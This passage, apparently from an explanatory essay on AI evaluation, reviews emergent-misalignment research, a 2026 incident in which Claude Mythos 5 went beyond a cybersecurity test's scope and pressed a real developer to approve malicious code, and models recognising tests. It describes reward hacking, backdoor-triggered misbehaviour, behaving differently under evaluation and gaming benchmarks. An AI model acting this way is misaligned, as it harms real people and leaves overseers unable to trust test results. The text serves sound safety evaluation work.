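In one comparison, the researchers used similarly flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code to teach a class on security. Training on these examples did not produce the broad misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour on other questions was not simply a habit of writing bad code spreading. The result resembles how people attribute behaviour to character. A burglar who opens a door gives more reason to expect other crimes than a locksmith who opens the same door for its owner.

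Other researchers have found the same effect with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, traced the effect partly to patterns of internal activity that resemble a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misbehaviour, so a general tendency isn't necessarily hard to change.

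MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to ordinary training than researchers who set out to make models worse. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly in other ways. After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks as an agent. An evaluator who only chatted with this model would have concluded that the problem was gone.

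These findings suggest that, in the two-level model of performance, bad conduct has a general part as well as a part specific to each task. An AI model that deceives users about code therefore deserves more suspicion on other tasks. An ordinary bug is much weaker evidence of bad conduct, because it may result from a lack of skill.

### Traits that shift with the wording

Evaluators can also ask a model what it is like, but the answers often depend on how they ask. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave models personality questionnaires with instructions that differed in wording but not in meaning. The scores changed with the wording, and also when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed different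 political views when they could answer freely than when they had to pick an option.

Larger models seem more consistent in some ways. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models made more coherent choices, with fewer circular preferences. However, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to follow instructions made their descriptions of themselves more stable, but that these descriptions did not reliably predict what the models did.

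A model may have stable tendencies even if its answers to a questionnaire are unstable. People are often wrong about how much they drink, so a doctor who wants to know will not rely on one question. The experiments on emergent misalignment measure how a model responds to many requests, so they do not depend on how it describes itself.

Even those tendencies depended on context. The models that Betley and colleagues had trained on flawed code misbehaved more often when asked to answer in a format that looked like code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about half the time with the marker, and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The tendency affected answers on many subjects, but an evaluator who didn't know about the marker would almost never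 have seen it.

### An attack during a test

A serious incident in July 2026 raised the question of whether a model's bad behaviour came from the model or from its situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real developer to approve the malicious code.

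One explanation is that the model treated the developer as part of the exercise. A model that attacks someone it believes is fictional might be harmless outside the fiction, just as an actor's threats on stage do not show that the actor is violent.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this explanation by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

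This makes the stage a poor comparison, because an actor has good reason to believe the victim is acting. But it doesn't prove that the model represented its victims as real while attacking them. Models' answers vary with the question, so a direct question about harm may prompt an assessment that played no part in the model's work on the task. Still, a model that can recognise the harm when asked and attacks anyway is dangerous, whether or not it represented the victims as real during the attack.

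Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. In Kelley's test, this similarity is consensus information, which suggests that the situation is a cause of the behaviour. But companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may share a fault. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that the setting is simulated.

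### When a model may recognise a test

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have improved because they were trained better or because they detected that they were being evaluated. If both explanations predict equally good behaviour in the test, that behaviour is not evidence for one over the other.

The Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015 showed how much this difference can matter. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, but on the road the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. Because the software was a lasting part of the car, by Handfield and Bird's argument we should probably describe the car as disposed to run cleanly under test conditions, rather than as a clean car with a masked tendency to pollute.

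Current models recognise many tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without being certain of it or acting differently, so results from those cases may still be useful.

In the worst case, however, it would make a clean record much weaker evidence. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 300 tests, but in 288 of them its reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. By the earlier calculation, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 1%. If good behaviour in those 288 tests is no guide to how the model behaves without such reasoning, only the other 12 count, and the upper bound rises to about 22%. The evaluator would need about 7,500 tests to get 300 that count and bring the bound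 back down to 1%. Even then, those 300 might be the tests that give the model the least incentive to misbehave.

Ideally, recognising a test makes no difference to what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance and distinguishes it from awareness. A model could recognise every test and still be tested fairly, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change whether or not an inspector is in the shop. Anthropic encourages this in its document on how Claude should behave, where it advises Claude to act as if the consequences may be real.

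Anthropic's tests give some evidence that Mythos 5.2 is not fully invariant. As cheema describes them, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with AISI's 96%, which includes cases where the model only considered that it might be in a test.

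cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggested. Awareness could thus make a badly behaved model look good or a well-behaved one look bad. An evaluator could learn more by giving a model the same task in versions that differ only in how much they resemble a test, and comparing what it does.

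Training can also make test results misleading even when a model is unaware that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. A model that has practised on thousands of similar scenarios may give the approved response because the scenario is familiar, and do something else when the details change. Testing with new scenarios would expose this problem, but not if the model recognises them as tests.

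Another approach is to study how a model reaches its choices, as an engineer can study a pump controller's design. The reasoning a model writes before acting offers some evidence, but the invalid justifications from Mythos 5 show that it can be hard to interpret. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that help people catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

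### Low risk without trust in the model

People can be confident that a model will not cause a catastrophe without knowing what it is disposed to do. Similarly, a firm may be sure that a new employee won't bankrupt it because the employee cannot sign cheques. This confidence doesn't depend on the employee's honesty, and it gives the firm no reason to let the employee start signing them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of argument. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that tests have missed, and makes separate claims about their tendencies. It says the models are very unlikely to have severe, "pervasive" misalignment that is still unknown. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. Its listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes,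 and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they become larger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

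Agreeing with the rating therefore did not mean judging the models' character favourably. The overall risk can be small even when estimates of a model's tendencies are very uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability that a model has a dangerous tendency could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, but a model with that tendency has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000.

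Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, without running new tests. It is therefore better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process.

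METR had relied on similar reasons before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, citing their limited capabilities and experience with earlier models. Experience with earlier models is useful only if later ones keep the same tendencies. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence about its alignment.

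The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited also weakens as models improve. If a later model with a dangerous tendency had a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same uncertainty about its tendencies would put the overall risk between 0.1% and 3%. Evaluators would then need much better evidence of what the model is disposed to do before they could call the risk low.
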